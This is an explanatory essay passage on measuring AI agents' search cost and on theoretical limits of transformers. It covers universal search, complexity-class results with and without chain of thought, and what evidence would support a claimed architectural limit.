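Attempts can differ in length, so the number of attempts isn't always a fair measure of computation. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the example of finding a secret n-bit string that only brute force can reveal. One solver tries all 2ⁿ strings. Another guesses the first k bits and tries every ending, which takes 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps per attempt but succeeds on average once in 2ᵏ attempts. With 20 bits and k = 10, each attempt takes 1,024 steps and succeeds once in 1,024 times, so the second solver needs about a million steps on average, as many as the first solver takes to try every string.

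They therefore divide the length of a successful path by its probability, and call the result *proper time*. When many paths lead to success, they use the expected cost of restarting after t steps:

cost per success = t / F(t)

F(t) is the chance of success within t steps, which a capability curve also shows. In the earlier example, the warehouse agent succeeded in three of four attempts, after 240,000, 290,000 and 420,000 tokens. Setting the limit at each of those points gives 960,000, 580,000 and 560,000 tokens per success, so 420,000 is the best limit, though four attempts give only a rough estimate. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, F(t) is zero, so the number of tokens per success is infinite.

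### Levin's universal search

Blind search can also go through programs instead of answers. Leonid Levin described a method for doing this in 1973, for problems whose solutions are quick to check. In the simple version in *The New AI*, the search sets a time limit T and gives every program a share of it, with larger shares for more probable programs. If none of them solves the problem, it doubles T and tries again. If each extra bit of length halves a program's share, and some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in time T_A, then

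time for universal search ≤ about 2^ℓ × T_A

Suppose a 40-bit program could read the signs and choose the right doors, taking a millisecond per room. Universal search would need about 35 years per room, or roughly 1,000 years for 30 rooms. Guessing doors at one attempt per millisecond would take about 36 million years for 30 rooms. The gap widens with more rooms, because the running time of universal search grows only as fast as the running time of the program it finds.

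Universal search complicates any claim about an unlimited budget. An agent that can run code could write such a search without understanding the signs, and with enough time and memory, the search would solve any checkable problem that some program can solve. Anyone who claims that an agent does no better than blind search therefore has to specify which problem sizes and budgets the claim covers.

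Achille and Soatto argue that training is valuable because it speeds up the search for a solution. If a model has learned enough to predict 30 of the program's 40 bits, the factor falls from 2⁴⁰ to 2¹⁰, and finding the program takes about a second per room. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data shares with the solution. If time carries no penalty, brute force can succeed without learning, so they would measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computing power. Their theory assumes a reliable way to check answers.

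A model that rarely succeeds alone can also guide a search. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues tested this in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, the game that the warehouse resembles. A neural network assigned probabilities to moves, and the search gave priority to sequences that were short and probable. The paper proves that if the network gives a solution of d moves a probability of π, the search examines at most d/π positions before finding a solution. For a 20-move solution with a probability of one in 1,000, that is at most 20,000 positions. The software must be able to return to earlier positions, which a real warehouse wouldn't allow.

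### What theorems say about transformers

Only a theorem can cover models that nobody has trained. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which processes the whole text in parallel. A transformer that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the question is.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare transformers with standard classes of problems. A problem belongs to a class if a single method of the kind that defines the class solves it for inputs of every length.

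| Class | What is enough to solve the problem |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1 |
| L | A program whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input length, enough for a few counters |
| P | A program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length |

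The circuits can get wider as the input grows, but no faster than some fixed power of its length. Each class includes the ones above it. TC⁰ is known to be larger than AC⁰. Most researchers believe P is larger than TC⁰, but no one has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how written reasoning changes what a transformer can compute. Earlier work had shown that transformers without written reasoning can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the number of reasoning tokens grows logarithmically with the input length, they can solve only problems in L. If it can grow polynomially, they can solve exactly the problems in P.

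One example is the problem of whether a robot can get from one room of a maze to another through one-way doors. If the standard conjectures are right, no transformer that answers without intermediate reasoning steps can solve it for mazes of every size. A transformer can solve it if the number of reasoning steps grows with the square of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer with T reasoning steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

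Some puzzles are probably outside P. Orseau and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input length. If P doesn't contain all such problems, as most researchers believe, no transformer can solve every Sokoban floor with a polynomial amount of reasoning. No ordinary computer program could do so in polynomial time either, so this limit isn't specific to language models. It also doesn't rule out solving a particular floor.

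### Lower bounds on composition

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on combining two facts. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the mothers' professions, and asks for the profession of John's mother. A single layer has to summarise the professions before it has worked out who John's mother is. With H attention heads, vectors of length d and p bits per number, the summary holds at most H(d + 1)p bits. A full list of professions, with n possible values for each, takes n log₂ n bits. If

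H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

the layer must get some questions wrong. For a layer with 16 heads, vectors of length 64 and 16 bits per number, the summary holds 16,640 bits. The theorem says nothing about 1,000 people, whose list takes about 10,000 bits. For 2,000 people it takes about 21,900 bits, and the layer must answer at least 8% of random questions incorrectly.

Peng and colleagues say that this result does not hold for models with more than one layer, because a second layer can use the first layer's output. Modern language models have dozens of layers. They also prove that for long chains, such as the mother of the mother of the mother, the number of reasoning steps a single layer needs grows at least with the square root of n. Their third theorem covers any number of layers but applies only to models that answer without written reasoning. It also depends on unproved conjectures and may apply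 only to very long inputs.

### Does a theorem cover the agent?

Some papers prove that transformers can compute anything a computer can, while others prove that they can't. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, explain that these papers often study different things. A deployed model has a fixed context window and fixed numerical precision, but many of the positive proofs let one or the other grow with the input, which in effect uses a different model for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about P also lets precision grow.

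Cui and colleagues show that, for a fixed model, what the system can compute depends heavily on how the harness manages the context. If the harness summarises old text whenever the window fills up (compaction), the system has only a fixed amount of memory. If it lets the model run Python and manages the calls suitably, the system can compute anything computable, whichever transformer it uses. A fixed memory can still be large enough for a benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with compaction show.

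*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed transformer with fixed precision can't correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with written reasoning. One reason is that rounding eventually makes different positions in the text look the same. The paper also proves that an agent with expandable memory and a few simple tools can carry out any computation.

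They compared the two setups on 1,300 expressions with up to 30 operations. The agent's harness kept the expression in memory and had the model choose and calculate one operation at a time. For three small models, the agent's accuracy on 30-operation expressions was 18 to 35 percentage points higher than the single model's. Over all the expressions, the agent setup raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 72.9% to 83.4%. But the expressions were far too short for the theorem to explain the single model's mistakes. Ordinary errors that add up over many operations are a more likely cause.

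| Result | System it covers | Does it cover an agent with tools and memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Only problems in TC⁰ without reasoning | A transformer that answers at once | No |
| Exactly P with polynomial reasoning (Merrill and Sabharwal) | An idealised transformer whose precision grows | The upper limit does, if the agent takes polynomially many steps and its tools run in polynomial time |
| Errors in combining two facts (Peng and colleagues) | A single layer | No |
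| No arithmetic at every length (Qiao and colleagues) | A fixed model without tools | No |
| Any computation possible (Qiao and colleagues) | An agent with memory and simple tools | Yes |

Researchers prove that a transformer can solve a problem by constructing suitable weights by hand. Training may never produce those weights, so the positive results don't show that a model has learned anything. The negative results do apply to trained models, because training can't produce weights that don't exist. But a model that can't solve a problem at every length may still solve it at every length in a benchmark.

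### What researchers call a fundamental failure

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines fundamental failures as ones that are usually "intrinsic to LLM architectures" and appear across many tasks. Its examples include errors in counting, arithmetic and combining facts, as well as cognitive biases and the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't infer "B is A".

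A failure can appear across many tasks without being built into the network's design. According to the survey, the reversal curse doesn't affect BERT, which is also a transformer but learns from the text on both sides of a gap. The survey attributes the curse to training in one direction and lists ways to reduce it by reversing facts in the training data. It also traces cognitive biases partly to human text and human raters, both of which a developer could change without changing the design.

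The theorems don't show that counting is a limit of the architecture either. TC⁰ circuits can count, and even multiply two long numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ without written reasoning if their vectors and precision can grow with the input. Real models have fixed sizes, so they must fail at some length, but this doesn't explain mistakes on short lists. The survey itself notes that written reasoning helps with combining facts, as the theory would predict.

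Other papers use similar words for different claims. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) suggests that reasoning models probably share the architectural constraints of earlier models, but says this still needs testing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) relies partly on the existence of problems that no algorithm can solve. That limit applies to every computer program, and it can't explain why an agent fails a puzzle with a known solution.

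"Fundamental" is a reasonable label for a failure that is common and hard to fix in current models. It is misleading if readers take it to mean that no transformer could do better.

### What would support a limit on a class

One way to establish a limit is to prove it for the system that failed. The proof would have to account for the model's written reasoning, precision, context handling and tools, and apply to puzzles of the size that the system failed to solve. Such a proof is unlikely to work if the agent can run code and a short program solves the puzzles, because the model usually has some chance of writing that program.

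The alternative is to show by experiment that the agent does no better than blind search over a stated range of sizes and budgets. The evidence would have to meet several conditions:

1. Every puzzle has a solution that the grader accepts, and blind search gets the same feedback as the agent.
2. The agent's cost per success rises as fast as that of blind search over several sizes, including some small enough to produce successes.
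3. The result holds when attempts are long enough and the harness provides useful tools and keeps what the agent has learned.
4. It holds when the agent receives the rules or a worked example that doesn't give away the answer.
5. It holds on fresh puzzles with different stories and layouts.

Meeting these conditions would support the claim that one model has a limit. Extending that claim to all transformers would still require a theorem, because later models might do better, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

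The River Crossing results from *The Illusion of Thinking* suggest that the models tested in 2025 lacked a skill, but they don't meet this standard. The models had no tools. A model that failed all 25 attempts at a given size could still have a success probability as high as 11%. A player choosing at random among four options for 11 moves would find a particular solution about once in four million attempts, so a model could be thousands of times better than random play and still fail all 25. A stronger test would run thousands of attempts on the smallest puzzles that the models fail, with and without code, and compare the results with random play.
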